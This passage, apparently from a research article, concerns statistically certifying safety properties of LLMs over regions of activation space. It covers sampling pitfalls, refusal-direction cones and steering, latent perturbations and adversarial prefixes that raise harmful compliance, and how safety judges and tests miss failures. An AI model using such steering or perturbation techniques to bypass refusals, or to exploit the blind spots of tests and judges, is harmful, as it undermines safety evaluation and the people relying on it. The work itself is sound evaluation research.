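Almost all uniform draws from a high-dimensional ball land near its surface. In the earlier 4,096-dimensional example, half of them land in the outermost 0.017% of the radius. When the ball contains perturbations around a recorded activation, nearly every test therefore uses a perturbation of almost the maximum size, and the tests will miss failures that only moderate perturbations cause. Researchers can avoid this by first drawing the perturbation's length evenly between zero and the maximum, then drawing its direction.

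In a box, by contrast, uniform draws almost never land near the corners. Suppose each of 4,096 coordinates runs from −1 to 1. The corners are at distance 64 from the centre, but nearly all draws are between 36 and 38 from it. A draw lands near a corner only if every coordinate is close to −1 or 1. If "close" means in the outer tenth of the range at either end, the probability is $0.2^{10}$, or about one in ten million, in ten dimensions, and about $10^{-2863}$ in 4,096.

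Almost every random point in the box is close to at least one side. With 4,096 coordinates, there is a 99.97% chance that at least one is within 0.1% of either end of its range. A test can therefore include thousands of points near the box's boundary and give no information about the corners, where a linear score has its worst value.

### A rare failure can be very close

Failures can be rare among random perturbations and still be close to the original activation. Suppose that we add Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ to each coordinate of an activation that passes, and that the failing points are everything beyond a flat boundary at distance $d$. Only the component of the noise perpendicular to the boundary matters, and this is a single normal variable with standard deviation $\sigma$. The noise causes a failure when this component exceeds $d$, so

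$$V = \Phi(-d/\sigma), \qquad d = -\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(V),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution.

Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, use this formula to explain why image classifiers that cope well with noise still fail under tiny, well-chosen changes. The distance $d$ doesn't depend on the number of dimensions, but the length of a typical noise vector does, since it is about $\sigma\sqrt{n}$. In 4,096 dimensions, that is $64\sigma$:

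| Violation probability $V$ | Clean samples needed to certify it at 95% confidence | Distance to the nearest failure | Typical distance of a sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 299 | $2.33\sigma$ | $64\sigma$ |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | $3.09\sigma$ | $64\sigma$ |
| One in a million | 2,995,731 | $4.75\sigma$ | $64\sigma$ |
| One in a trillion | About 3 trillion | $7.03\sigma$ | $64\sigma$ |

Three million clean samples are therefore compatible with a failure more than 13 times closer than the samples. Increasing the number of samples from 299 to three million only doubles the distance to the nearest possible failure. $V$ would have to be around $10^{-892}$ for that distance to reach $64\sigma$.

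The formula is exact for a harm classifier with a linear final layer, like those Kezins and colleagues tested, if the noise is added to that layer's input. It can be badly wrong when the boundary isn't flat. Suppose every point more than $67.4\sigma$ from the activation fails. About one noise sample in a million goes that far, so $V$ is again one in a million, but the nearest failure is $67.4\sigma$ away rather than $4.75\sigma$. A tiny region of failures could also be much closer than the formula predicts and add almost nothing to $V$.

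Ford and colleagues give a related result about the distance from a noisy sample, rather than from the original point, to the nearest failure. It holds for failing sets of any shape. By the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality, at least half of the noisy samples lie within $-\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(V)$ of a failure. If $V$ really is one in a million, at least half of the samples are within $4.75\sigma$ of a failure, and at least 99% are within $7.1\sigma$. In the example with the curved boundary, the original activation is far from any failure, but the samples $64\sigma$ away from it are only about $3.4\sigma$ from one. If $V$ is zero, there may be no failures at all.

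Ford and colleagues tested the flat-boundary formula on real networks by comparing its predictions with the nearest errors that a gradient search could find. For classifiers trained on the standard image datasets CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, the two distances were close for most test images. In one ImageNet example, noise with $\sigma = 0.08$ made the classifier label a picture of a panda a "miniature poodle" in 0.1% of draws. The formula predicts such an error at distance 0.246, and the search found one at 0.189. When any wrong class counted, the search found an error at 0.024.

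One classifier of handwritten digits did not fit the pattern. Its developers had trained it to withstand small, deliberately chosen changes to its input, and it did so better than an ordinary classifier. But in one kind of Gaussian noise its accuracy was 78%, compared with 97% for the ordinary classifier. Ford and colleagues attribute this to a boundary that is far from flat. We therefore can't infer the distance to the nearest failure from a small $V$ unless we know something about the boundary's shape.

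### Flat plateaus with steep sides

The earlier experiments in *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs* found sharp boundaries in activation space. Moving between unrelated prompts usually crossed only one boundary, although hundreds or thousands of units in the network switched on or off along the way. Moving between similar prompts often changed the output steadily, with no visible boundary. The same pattern appeared in several other model families, but not in Gemma.

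In *Activation plateaus*, Shinkle and Heimersheim (2025) traced how the flat areas between such boundaries, called plateaus, arise in GPT-2 Large. They moved one activation gradually towards another and recorded the effect at each later layer. The plateaus became flatter and their boundaries steeper with every layer. When they froze the outputs of the feed-forward networks, the plateaus disappeared, while freezing the attention outputs made little difference. Each feed-forward network was most sensitive to its input near the boundary, and these sensitivities roughly multiply from layer to layer. If each of 30 layers stretched distances near the boundary by 20%, those distances would grow by a factor of about 240.

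Passing scores are less informative on a plateau than on a smooth slope. On a slope, scores get worse as points approach the failing region, so a large margin at every sampled point is some reassurance. On a plateau, a point just inside the boundary scores almost as well as one in the middle, so every sampled point can pass by a large margin even when many of them are a short step from failure.

A boundary in activation space can separate refusing from complying. In *Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins*, Finlayson, Pernice and colleagues (2026) sent circles of activations through several layers and measured where the layers moved neighbouring points closer together or further apart. Recorded activations lay in separate basins, where neighbouring points moved closer together. Between the basins were barriers, where the points moved sharply apart. In Llama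 3 8B Instruct, activations from refusals and compliant answers fell into different basins. Moving the activation at a single token position into the refusal basin was enough to make the model refuse a harmless request. A region that lies mostly in the refusal basin but crosses the barrier at one end could easily pass a random test.

Some failures are easier to find with random tests. In *The Rogue Scalpel*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) found that random perturbation directions raised harmful compliance by 1 to 13 percentage points, depending on the model and prompt. When failures are this common, a few hundred random draws will usually include one.

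### Do edges fail first?

Whether a cone is weakest at its edges depends on how the effects of its basis vectors combine. Wollschläger and colleagues expected their cones to degrade first at the basis vectors. The edges are weakest in the earlier toy model with a single refusal direction, but other scores can be worst in the middle.

There is some evidence that real models respond more strongly to pure directions than to mixtures. Heimersheim and Mendel (2024), in *Activation plateaus and sensitive directions*, predicted that models would generally resist small perturbations but respond more strongly to perturbations towards a feature (a direction the model uses to represent a concept). Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, tested this by rotating an activation towards single directions and towards mixtures of two, each time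 until the output at a late layer changed by more than a set amount.

Let $x_1$ and $x_2$ be the two parts of a mixture, each divided by the amount needed when that direction acts alone. The researchers fitted the points at which the mixtures crossed the threshold with the curve

$$x_1^p + x_2^p = 1.$$

If $p = 2$, the model's response depends only on the overall size of the perturbation in these units, so a mixture of directions has the same effect as a pure direction of equal size. If $p > 2$, a mixture must be larger than a pure direction to have the same effect.

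In Gemma-2-9B, the median $p$ was 2.30 for directions that represent concepts such as gender, wealth or a particular language, and about 2.02 for random directions. In five other models, $p$ was also above 2 for concept directions. The difference is consistent but small, since at $p = 2.3$ an equal mixture of two directions needs a push only about 5% larger than either direction alone. The true effect may be stronger, because the researchers had only approximations of the model's features. In a toy network with known features, $p$ was between 3 and 3.4, and it fell towards 2 as they rotated the test directions away from the features.

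Suppose that a cone's five basis vectors were features of this kind, all equally strong, and that the same rule applied to mixtures of all five. A direction with coefficients $s_1, \dots, s_5$ and length 1 would have a combined effect of

$$s_1^p + s_2^p + s_3^p + s_4^p + s_5^p.$$

With $p = 2.3$, this is 1 at each basis vector and 0.79 at the centre of the cone. If adding a direction caused a refusal only when its effect was at least 0.9, all five edges would pass and most of the interior would fail. If the property were instead that the model's output stays the same under perturbation, the edges would fail first. So where the weakest point lies depends on the property as well as the cone.

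Whether the edges fail first also depends on how researchers fit the cone. Wollschläger and colleagues used 256 sampled directions in each training batch. In five dimensions, an average of only 0.44 of these would lie within 10 degrees of an edge, so training on random samples alone would rarely correct a weak edge. Edges could therefore fail first even if nothing about the model made them special. The researchers correct for this with an extra term that gives the basis vectors as much weight as all the samples combined, but the faces between them may then become the weakest part.

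Some bases have very weak edges. Winninger looked for refusal directions in Qwen 3 8B with a method that ranks them by importance, and wanted each one to steer the model. Adding the top direction made the model refuse harmless requests. The second did the same for some requests but soon turned the output into nonsense, the third and fourth had no meaningful effect, and the fifth never caused a refusal. Winninger wasn't sure whether this reflected the model's geometry or a mistake in the implementation.

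Random draws from a cone built on such a basis could still give good results. Suppose that only the first basis vector has any effect, and that a direction works if its cosine with that vector is at least 0.1. Then four of the five edges fail, but 85% of uniform directions in the cone work. The median result is good, and the failures appear in the low tail.

### Ways to test the edges

The simplest remedy is to test each basis vector directly. A five-dimensional cone has only five, so five tests are enough to check them if the score has no noise. Getting near all five by uniform sampling takes 13,400 draws.

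Stratified sampling extends this to the rest of the boundary by giving each part of the cone its own samples. For a five-dimensional cone, the parts are the 25 faces and the interior. Researchers sample a face by drawing directions uniformly from the smaller cone built on the basis vectors that span it. By the union bound, 623 clean samples from each of the 26 parts give 95% confidence that $V$ is at most 1% on all of them. That takes 16,198 directions in total, not many more than it takes to land near each edge once by chance.

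The ten faces made of two basis vectors are simple enough to check on a grid. Each is a 90-degree arc, so testing one direction per degree takes 89 tests between its two ends, or 890 for all ten arcs.

A 4,096-dimensional box has too many corners for stratification to work, so a worst-case search is more practical. The search starts from a sampled point, preferably one with a poor score, and changes it step by step to make the score worse. In *Probing the Robustness of Large Language Models Safety to Latent Perturbations*, Gu, Huang and colleagues (2025) found that gradient-guided perturbations generally caused more safety failures than random ones. In Liu and colleagues' simulations of a robot arm, adversarial sampling also improved accuracy when there were enough samples, although progress still slowed as the number of dimensions grew.

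A search for failures may find none because it stalled where the gradient is almost zero, so finding none is only weak evidence that none exist. Ford and colleagues examined several published defences for image classifiers that had seemed robust because they flattened the gradients. The failures were still there, and the defended classifiers performed no better in random noise than an undefended one. Although random tests miss some failures that a search can find, they can also show that a search isn't working.

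Without running more tests, researchers can supplement a boxplot or an average with the lowest success rates in the sample, which come with the guarantees described earlier. With 256 sampled directions, they can be 95% confident that at most about 4.6% of the cone does worse than the seventh-lowest rate. They should report these figures separately for the edges, the faces and the interior, since combining them would again hide a weak edge.

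If the edges fail, researchers can claim the property for a smaller region. Excluding all directions within 10 degrees of a basis vector removes only 0.17% of a five-dimensional cone, but requiring every direction to be at least 10 degrees from the cone's boundary removes 81%. They can also tilt each basis vector towards the centre and use the tilted vectors as the edges of a narrower cone. In the toy model with a single refusal direction at the centre, a tilt of 10 degrees raises the weakest cosine from 0.45 to 0.60, so the push needed at the edges falls by a quarter.

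Researchers can also drop a weak basis vector. For Gemma 2 2B, Wollschläger and colleagues found that success rates stopped improving after four dimensions when they chose the best of several sampled directions for each prompt, so removing the fifth might lose little. Any smaller cone has its own edges, which also need testing. If the researchers used earlier failures to decide how to shrink the cone, they also need fresh samples to test the interior.

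## What if each sampled point can itself be scored only by sampling?

Most of the bounds so far assume that researchers can score a point exactly. They can for a harm classifier that takes an activation as input, but not for a behavioural property. For example, whether removing a direction makes a model comply depends on the prompt, any randomness in the output, and the judge that scores it. The failure rate $f(h)$ is the probability that the property fails at point $h$ for a random prompt and a random output, and a test can only estimate it.

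Wollschläger and colleagues generated outputs deterministically, so each direction had a fixed success rate on their benchmark. That rate is only an estimate if the claim covers other prompts. Suppose every direction in a cone has a true success rate of 65%, and researchers test each of 256 directions on its own 100 random prompts. Each measured rate has a standard error of 4.8 percentage points, so the lowest will typically be only a little over 50%. Sampling error alone can therefore produce a long lower whisker on a boxplot.

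### Joint and pointwise guarantees

A joint guarantee covers a point, a prompt and an output drawn together. It limits the probability that this combination fails:

$$\mathbb{E}_{h\sim\mu}[f(h)] \le \varepsilon.$$

A pointwise guarantee limits the share of points with a high failure rate:

$$\Pr_{h\sim\mu}\big(f(h) \ge \delta\big) \le \varepsilon.$$

This is the measure claim $V \le \varepsilon$ with the score $s(h) = f(h) - \delta$. The joint guarantee is weaker, because it can hold while some points always fail. In all three of these regions, 1% of random combinations fail:

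| Region | Joint failure probability | Share of points with $f \ge 5\%$ |
|---|---|---|
| Every point fails 1% of the time | 1% | 0% |
| 1% of points always fail, the rest never do | 1% | 1% |
| 20% of points fail 5% of the time, the rest never do | 1% | 20% |

A test with one trial per point can't tell these regions apart. An attacker who can choose the point would succeed 1% of the time in the first region and every time in the second.

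Markov's inequality gets us from the joint guarantee to a pointwise one. Points with $f(h) \ge \delta$ contribute at least $\delta$ times their share to the average failure rate, so

$$\Pr\big(f(h) \ge \delta\big) \le \frac{\mathbb{E}[f(h)]}{\delta}.$$

The third region shows that this limit can't be improved without further assumptions. To establish that at most 1% of points have a failure rate of 5% or more, we need to show that the joint failure probability is at most 0.05%. At 95% confidence, that takes 5,990 trials without a failure, each with a new point, prompt and output.

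### N points with m trials each

Researchers who want a verdict on each sampled point have to test it repeatedly. With $N$ points and $m$ trials each, a false certificate can arise because the sample happens to contain no bad points, or because a bad point passes all its trials by luck. We can give each of these errors half of $\beta$. If $V > \varepsilon$, the probability of drawing no bad points is below $(1-\varepsilon)^N$. A point with $f(h) \ge \delta$ passes $m$ trials with probability at most $(1-\delta)^m$, and the union bound multiplies this by $N$. The requirements are therefore

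$$(1-\varepsilon)^N \le \frac{\beta}{2}, \qquad N(1-\delta)^m \le \frac{\beta}{2}.$$

With 256 points and $\beta = 0.05$, the first condition gives $\varepsilon = 1.43\%$, compared with 1.16% for exact scores. The second gives the number of trials:

| Failure rate to rule out, $\delta$ | Clean trials per point | Total outputs for 256 points |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 88 | 22,528 |
| 5% | 181 | 46,336 |
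| 1% | 919 | 235,264 |

Doubling the number of points adds only about 14 trials per point at $\delta = 5\%$.

We need fewer outputs if we only care about the share of bad points, and not which ones they are. When $V > \varepsilon$, the chance that a random point produces at least one failure in $m$ trials is more than $\varepsilon\,(1-(1-\delta)^m)$. With $\varepsilon = 1\%$, $\delta = 5\%$ and 59 trials per point, 314 points without a failure are enough, which takes 18,526 outputs. Using one trial per point needs the fewest outputs, 5,990, the same number we got from Markov's inequality.

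But this calculation requires new prompts for every point. If all the points share one set of prompts, an unlucky set could let every bad point pass at once. The union bound still works with shared prompts because it doesn't need independence.

Requiring every run to be clean is strict. If every point failed 0.1% of the time, the 46,336 outputs in the table would contain about 46 failures. We can allow some failures by computing a Clopper-Pearson limit for each point.

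Suppose we sample 256 directions from a refusal cone, test each on 100 random prompts, and call a direction good if its true success rate is above 50%. We allow each direction a $0.025/256$ chance, about one in 10,000, of passing when it isn't good, so it needs at least 69 successes out of 100 to pass. If 248 directions pass and we treat the other eight as failures, we can say with 95% confidence that at most 6.1% of the cone has a true success rate of 50% or less.

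But only a strong cone would get 248 passes, because a direction with a true success rate of 65% has only about a 23% chance of reaching 69 successes. With 400 prompts per direction, the observed success rate needed to pass falls to about 60%, and most directions with a true rate of 65% would pass.

### A scenario bound with uncertain samples

*Certifiably Robust Policies for Uncertain Parametric Environments* (Schnitzer, Abate and Parker, 2024) proves a scenario bound for the same kind of problem. In one example, a drone must reach a target in unknown weather. Each day's weather is a random environment, and the drone's chance of success there is known only from trial flights. The researchers want to find a level of performance that the drone will reach in nearly all new environments.

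For each of $N$ sampled environments, they use the flights to compute a lower bound on performance, which is valid with probability at least $1-\gamma$. They take the lowest of these bounds as the guarantee. Requiring all $N$ bounds to be valid would use up too much of the confidence when $N$ is large, so they require only $K$ of them to be. They treat the other $N-K$ as samples that the solution is allowed to violate. If $\eta$ is the total error probability, the limit $\varepsilon$ on the share of environments with worse performance solves

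$$\sum_{i=0}^{N-K}\binom{N}{i}\varepsilon^i(1-\varepsilon)^{N-i} = \eta - \Pr(\text{more than } N-K \text{ bounds are invalid}).$$

The left side is the Clopper-Pearson sum with $N-K$ failures. The right side is the error budget left after accounting for the chance that too many bounds are invalid.

With 300 environments, $\gamma = 0.0001$ and $\eta = 0.01$, Schnitzer and colleagues report $\varepsilon = 2.7\%$. By our calculation, the same formula gives 2.2% if one bound is allowed to be invalid and 1.5% if performance is known exactly. The extra layer of uncertainty therefore raises $\varepsilon$ only slightly, but the experiments used up to a million simulated runs per environment. For the drone, the certified success probability was 0.710, and the true worst value among the sampled environments was 0.711. Performance fell below the guarantee in 0.3% of 1,000 new environments.

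The theorem carries over to directions if we replace the lower bound on performance with an upper limit on $f(h)$, which the Clopper-Pearson method can provide. For 256 directions, we could accept a one-in-1,000 chance that each direction's limit is wrong, instead of one in 10,240. Ruling out failure rates of 5% or more would then take 135 failure-free trials per direction instead of 181, but the limit on $V$ would rise from 1.4% to 2.2%. Each direction would need its own prompts, because the count of invalid limits assumes that errors are independent across directions.

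The proof also works only for fitting a single number, such as a performance threshold. It relies on the fact that a more cautious threshold is never riskier, and it doesn't cover fitting a box or a cone to uncertain samples.

### Bounding the outputs at one prompt

For a fixed prompt and intervention, only the output is random. Earlier methods estimated the probability of a harmful output by weighted sampling. But a language model also computes the probability of every token, and we can use these token probabilities to bound the probability of a harmful output with certainty.

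In *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models*, Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues (2026) treat the possible responses as a tree in which each branch adds a token. They assume that every continuation of a harmful partial response is also harmful, so the search can stop there and add the partial response's whole probability to a running total. This total is a lower bound on the true probability of harm, whichever branches the search explores.

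To choose branches, the researchers average a model's activations over 64 harmful responses and over 64 harmless ones. They then favour probable branches whose activations point from the harmless average towards the harmful one. If this direction is a poor guide, the bound is less useful but still valid.

They compared the search with ordinary sampling on four requests for dangerous or criminal help, with a budget of 1,000 generated tokens, enough for only about 11 to 95 complete responses. Sampling found no harmful responses, so the Clopper-Pearson lower limits were all zero, and the upper limits ranged from 3.8% to 28.4%. The search nearly always found a positive lower bound, but the highest was $1.3 \times 10^{-6}$ for a three-billion-parameter Llama model and $3 \times 10^{-14}$ for Microsoft's Phi-4.

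These bounds prove that harmful responses are possible. That is a weak conclusion, because a model that samples from its full vocabulary gives every text some probability. Certifying a point as safe requires an upper bound on the probability of a harmful response, and the only upper bound here came from sampling.

*BEAVER* (Suresh, Wadhwa and colleagues, 2025) computes a lower and an upper bound on the probability of a violation. Suppose a response starts with token A with probability 0.7, B with 0.2 and C with 0.1, and C is already a violation. The probability of a violation is then at least 10%. If 90% of the responses that start with A end safely immediately after it, 63% of all responses are known to be safe, so the probability of a violation is at most 37%. BEAVER repeatedly expands the most probable unfinished response, which brings the two bounds closer together.

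The team tested 12 models on prompts that could lead to leaked email addresses, insecure code, stereotypes or toxic text. They called a prompt risky if BEAVER proved that at least 10% of responses would be violations. In a comparison on six of the models, BEAVER ran each model 100 times per prompt, while a sampling method was allowed 1,000 runs. BEAVER still found 2.5 to 3.3 times as many risky prompts on three of the tasks. For insecure code, it found 25.0% of prompts risky, compared with 8.8% for sampling. On the email task, where responses had at most 16 tokens, the two methods found about the same number of risky prompts.

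However, the sampling method added up the probabilities of the distinct responses it had seen and ignored how often violations occurred. The comparison therefore doesn't show that BEAVER would beat a Clopper-Pearson interval. The responses on these tasks were also short, at most 48 tokens. In a long response, most of the probability may stay in unfinished branches, leaving the upper bound close to 100%. BEAVER also needs access to the full token probabilities, so it can't be used on many commercial models.

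Suresh and colleagues also combined BEAVER with random sampling. They drew 50 adversarial prefixes, put each in front of the same prompt, and proved that 29 of the resulting prompts were risky for Llama-3.2-3B. The 95% interval for the share of prefixes that BEAVER would certify as risky is 43.2% to 71.8%. Because each proof is certain, they didn't have to divide the error budget among the prefixes. But only the lower limit applies to the share that are truly risky, since BEAVER's bounds may have been too loose to prove that some of the other 21 were risky.

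The same design would work with 50 sampled directions in place of the prefixes. But certifying that the directions are safe would require BEAVER's upper bound on violations to be below $\delta$ for each one, and a claim about many prompts would still require sampling prompts.

### When the judge is wrong

All of this assumes that the judge is right. Let $t$ be the share of real failures that the judge flags (the true positive rate) and $u$ the share of passes that it wrongly flags (the false positive rate). Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Noisy but Valid*, use the fact that if the true failure rate is $f$, the flagged rate is

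$$q = u + (t-u)f, \qquad\text{so}\qquad f = \frac{q-u}{t-u}.$$

The formula for $f$ is the Rogan–Gladen correction from 1978. If a judge catches 70% of failures, wrongly flags 1% of passes and flags 2.4% of all outputs, the corrected failure rate is 2.0%. When $t$ and $u$ are close, the correction divides by a number near zero and becomes unstable, as *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) points out.

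False negatives are especially dangerous in zero-failure tests. Suppose that 4% of random combinations of point, prompt and output fail, and that the judge has no false positives but catches only 20% of failures. It flags 0.8% of outputs, so 299 trials have a 9% chance of producing no flags. With a perfect judge, the chance would be about five in a million. Since the flag rate $q$ is always at least $tf$, where $t$ is the fraction of failures the judge catches and $f$ is the failure rate, we have to divide the usual upper limit by $t$. With this judge, 299 trials without a flag support a failure rate of at most 5%, compared with 1% for a perfect judge. Supporting a limit of 1% would take 1,497 trials without a flag.

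Dividing by $t$ requires a lower limit on $t$, which has to come from failures that people have identified. If the judge caught 45 out of 50 known failures, $t$ is at least 78% with 97.5% confidence. We get an upper limit of 1.6% on the failure rate if we use the other half of a 5% error budget for the 299 trials.

If the judge catches none of the known failures, there is no useful limit. *Catching One in Five* (Zhang, Wang and Lei, 2026) studied an agent that takes food and drink orders. Its automated quality gate flagged none of 100 conversations in which human reviewers confirmed 23 distinct defects. With a flagged rate of zero, the correction can't recover the true failure rate. In a set of 220 conversations, the judge noted suspected bugs in 125, but the gate used neither these notes nor the judge's quality scores. So researchers should measure $t$ for the whole pipeline that produces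 the verdict, not just for the judge.

Feng and colleagues allow for uncertainty in both $t$ and $u$. To certify a failure rate below $\alpha$, they require the flagged rate to be lower than

$$\alpha' - z\sqrt{\frac{\alpha'(1-\alpha')}{n} + \alpha^2\,\frac{t(1-t)}{n_1} + (1-\alpha)^2\,\frac{u(1-u)}{n_0}}, \qquad \alpha' = u+(t-u)\alpha,$$

where $n$ is the number of judged outputs, $n_1$ and $n_0$ are the numbers of failures and passes labelled by people, and $z = 1.645$ for 95% confidence. For example, take $\alpha = 25\%$, $t = 90\%$, $u = 10\%$, 10,000 judged outputs, and 100 human labels of which 25 are failures. The uncorrected threshold $\alpha'$ is 30%, and the margin lowers it to 25%. About 98% of the variance comes from the human labels, so more judged outputs would barely help. The formula relies on a normal approximation, so for rare failures the researchers suggest Clopper-Pearson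 limits instead.

When failures are rare, it also makes sense to seek them out for people to label, since 100 random outputs with a 1% failure rate contain only one failure on average. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) shows how to choose the mix of labels that gives the shortest confidence interval. The labelled set can have a different share of failures from the test set, as long as $t$ and $u$ are the same in both.

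That condition may not hold for steered models, whose text can be unusual. In *Know Thy Judge*, Eiras, Zemour and colleagues (2025) found that changing only the style of outputs could raise a safety judge's false negative rate by up to 24 percentage points. If $t$ fell from 90% to 66%, the limit from a clean run would rise by about a third, which is tolerable. A bigger problem for pointwise guarantees is that $t$ can vary between points. A judge that catches 90% of failures overall may miss every failure from directions near one edge of a cone, and those directions would then pass regardless of the number of trials.

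In tests of refusal cones, a direction fails when the model doesn't comply, so the harm judge's false positives hide failures. If a direction's true success rate is 45%, and the judge labels 95% of harmful answers and 20% of harmless ones as harmful, the measured success rate is about 54%, and the direction wrongly passes a 50% threshold.

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) suggests that this kind of error is common. Using 6,642 human labels, it found that safety judges performed on average only slightly better than chance on responses to attacks, and that reported attack success rates were often much too high. Because people labelled only responses that another judge had already flagged, the labels can't show how many harmful responses that judge missed. The selection also left out most of the easy refusals, so the judges would probably do better on a full set of responses.

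## Do the sampled points resemble activations the model can produce?

Even with a perfect judge, a measure claim covers only the points that the sampling distribution $\mu$ is likely to produce. In normal use, a language model's activations come from users' prompts, but researchers often draw test points in some other way.

### Four ways to sample the same region

In 4,096 dimensions, almost all the volume of a ball of radius 1 around a recorded activation is near its surface. If the property fails at every point more than 0.95 from the centre, nearly every uniform draw from the ball fails. Gaussian noise with a typical length of 0.5 practically never reaches the points where the property fails, so $V$ is close to zero for the same region. Neither failure rate measures how often a prompt leads to a failure.

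Researchers can sample more realistic points by fitting a distribution to recorded activations. A single Gaussian can match their mean and covariance. But language-model activations are heavy-tailed and dominated by outliers (Parulekar and Liu, 2026, *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*), so a Gaussian produces extreme activations too rarely.

A more flexible option is a diffusion model, a network trained to turn random noise into realistic samples. *Learning a Generative Meta-Model of LLM Activations* (Luo, Feng and colleagues, 2026) trained several on a billion residual-stream activations from web text. It compared generated and real activations by the Fréchet distance, where lower means a closer match. For a one-billion-parameter Llama model, the best generator scored 0.53, while two sets of real activations were 0.22 apart. For an eight-billion-parameter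 Llama model, the figures were 5.93 and 2.60. The Fréchet distance depends only on averages and covariances, so even a perfect score wouldn't show that the tails match. The generator also produces activations for one token at a time, so it can't supply consistent activations for a whole prompt.

The fourth option is to run the model on real prompts, record the activations, and keep those that fall inside the region. Every test point is then an activation that the model produces. This can be practical even if the region misses many activations. About 23% of held-out harmful activations fell inside the box that Kezins and colleagues built for Llama, so about 1,300 new harmful prompts would supply the 299 points needed for a zero-failure test.

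Real prompts are less useful for very rare failures. Parulekar and Liu report that importance sampling over text often finds no input that triggers the rarest outputs, and then returns an estimate of zero. They ran multilevel splitting on activations instead, using a fitted distribution with heavier tails than a Gaussian. Splitting is normally guaranteed to be unbiased, but here the guarantee holds only as far as the fitted distribution matches the real distribution of activations.

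The tests compared splitting with Wu and Hilton's older method, Quadratic Logit Decomposition, on transformers with one, two and four layers. When overestimates and underestimates were penalized about equally, splitting did better in the one-layer and four-layer models and nearly tied in the two-layer model. When underestimates were penalized much more, the older method could do better because it tends to overestimate. Overestimates may be the better kind of error for a safety test, but the older method doesn't guarantee them.

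### Carrying a guarantee from one distribution to another

Suppose that test points come from $\mu$, while the points met in use come from another distribution, $\nu$. If the density of $\nu$ is nowhere more than $M$ times that of $\mu$, then

$$V_\nu = \int_R \mathbf{1}[s(h)\ge 0]\,\nu(h)\,dh \;\le\; M\int_R \mathbf{1}[s(h)\ge 0]\,\mu(h)\,dh = M\,V_\mu \le M\varepsilon.$$

This limit can't be improved without further information about where the failures are. The square from the first section reaches it exactly, because drawing half of the points from the corner that contains the failures gives $M = 50.5$ and raises the failure rate from 0.1% to 5.05%.

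The size of $M$ depends on which distribution is sampled. Near the basis vectors of a five-dimensional cone, rescaled convex combinations are about 20 times as dense as uniform directions, so a 1% limit under uniform sampling becomes about 20% under convex combinations. Certifying 1% under convex combinations using uniform draws would take about 5,900 clean samples instead of 299. When the samples are convex combinations and the limit is applied to uniform directions, $M$ is only about 2.8, because convex combinations still reach the centre of the cone fairly often.

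In thousands of dimensions, the rule is almost useless. Suppose that researchers test a ball of radius 1 uniformly, and that the activations met in use are uniform over a ball of radius 0.9 with the same centre. Every point met in use lies inside the tested region, but in 4,096 dimensions

$$M = \left(\frac{1}{0.9}\right)^{4096} \approx 10^{187}.$$

A useful guarantee for the smaller ball would require a tolerance below $10^{-187}$ for the larger one. Shrinking the radius by only 0.1% still gives $M \approx 60$, which raises a 1% limit to 60%.

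Researchers can relax the rule by letting the density ratio exceed $M$ on a small share $\delta$ of the points encountered in use. The limit then becomes $M\varepsilon + \delta$. This helps if only a few unusual activations have a high ratio, but it doesn't help in the example of the two balls, because the ratio is $10^{187}$ everywhere in the smaller ball.

If the test points come from prompts, researchers can compare those prompts with the prompts in use, without knowing any densities in activation space. For example, if questions about chemistry make up 0.1% of test prompts and 5% of prompts in use, $M$ is at least 50. It is exactly 50 if the chemistry questions are otherwise alike in both sets and no other kind of prompt has a higher ratio.

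### No prompt reproduces a steered activation

A prompt is a finite string of tokens from a finite vocabulary, so we could in principle list all prompts and the activations they produce. Any distribution with a density, such as a uniform distribution, a Gaussian or the distribution of samples from a diffusion model, gives this list zero probability. No finite $M$ therefore connects these distributions to the activations that prompts produce. The property could fail at every activation on the list, and $V$ could still be zero. If the score is continuous, the property also fails in a region around any point with a score above zero, but these regions may be too small for random draws to land in.

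Steering adds a vector to a real activation. *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* proves that, with probability one over the model's random initial weights, no prompt produces the resulting activation. The proof extends one from *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, in which Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) showed that different prompts almost surely produce different activations at the last token. They also made billions of comparisons on six models and found no two prompts with the same activation.

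The proof uses the squared distance between the steered activation from one prompt and the ordinary activation from another. This distance is a real-analytic function of the model's weights, meaning that it equals a power series near every point. Such a function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set with no volume. The proof constructs one choice of weights for which the distance isn't zero, so the second case applies. Random initial weights then avoid the zero-volume set with probability one, and gradient descent doesn't move them into it. The same holds for all pairs of prompts at once, because there are only countably many.

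The theorem covers random steering vectors and the usual kind, the difference between two average activations. A vector can be chosen to force a match at one token position, but the activations almost surely differ at the next position.

The proof assumes that the network uses smooth activation functions, such as GELU, and that the prompts used to compute the steering vector vary in length and wording. It also assumes exact arithmetic, but computers round, which matters in principle. Llama-3.2-1B has activations with 2,048 coordinates, so at 16 bits each there are about $10^{9864}$ possible vectors. A vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows $10^{10000}$ prompts of 2,000 tokens. Since there are more prompts than vectors, some prompts must share an activation at their last token, and counting alone can't rule out that one of them reproduces a given steered activation.

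The experiments found no prompt that reproduces the steered activations. They used Llama-3.2-1B, Qwen-2.5-0.5B and gemma-3-1b, with ten prompts for a refusal vector and ten for an "evil" persona vector. The search method, SipIt (Nikolaou et al.), tries every token in the vocabulary at the first position, keeps the one whose activation matches, and moves on to the next position. It recovered the original prompts from ordinary activations, but with steered activations it failed at the first token for every model and prompt. The first activation depends only on the first token, so the search covered every possible match at that position. It doesn't rule out a match at a later position in a longer prompt.

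Taking the nearest token at each position usually gave back the original prompt. In a separate test on Llama, the researchers put up to 64 worked examples before the request. With enough examples the model often stopped refusing, as it did under steering, but its activations moved further from the steered ones.

A guarantee over a region doesn't require the sampled points to match reachable activations exactly. Adding a random error of one billionth to a real activation almost surely gives a vector that no prompt produces, but the change is unlikely to matter. A tested point only needs to be close enough to a reachable one that its margin exceeds any change in the score between them. The theorem doesn't establish how close steered activations are to reachable ones, and the paper leaves this for future work.

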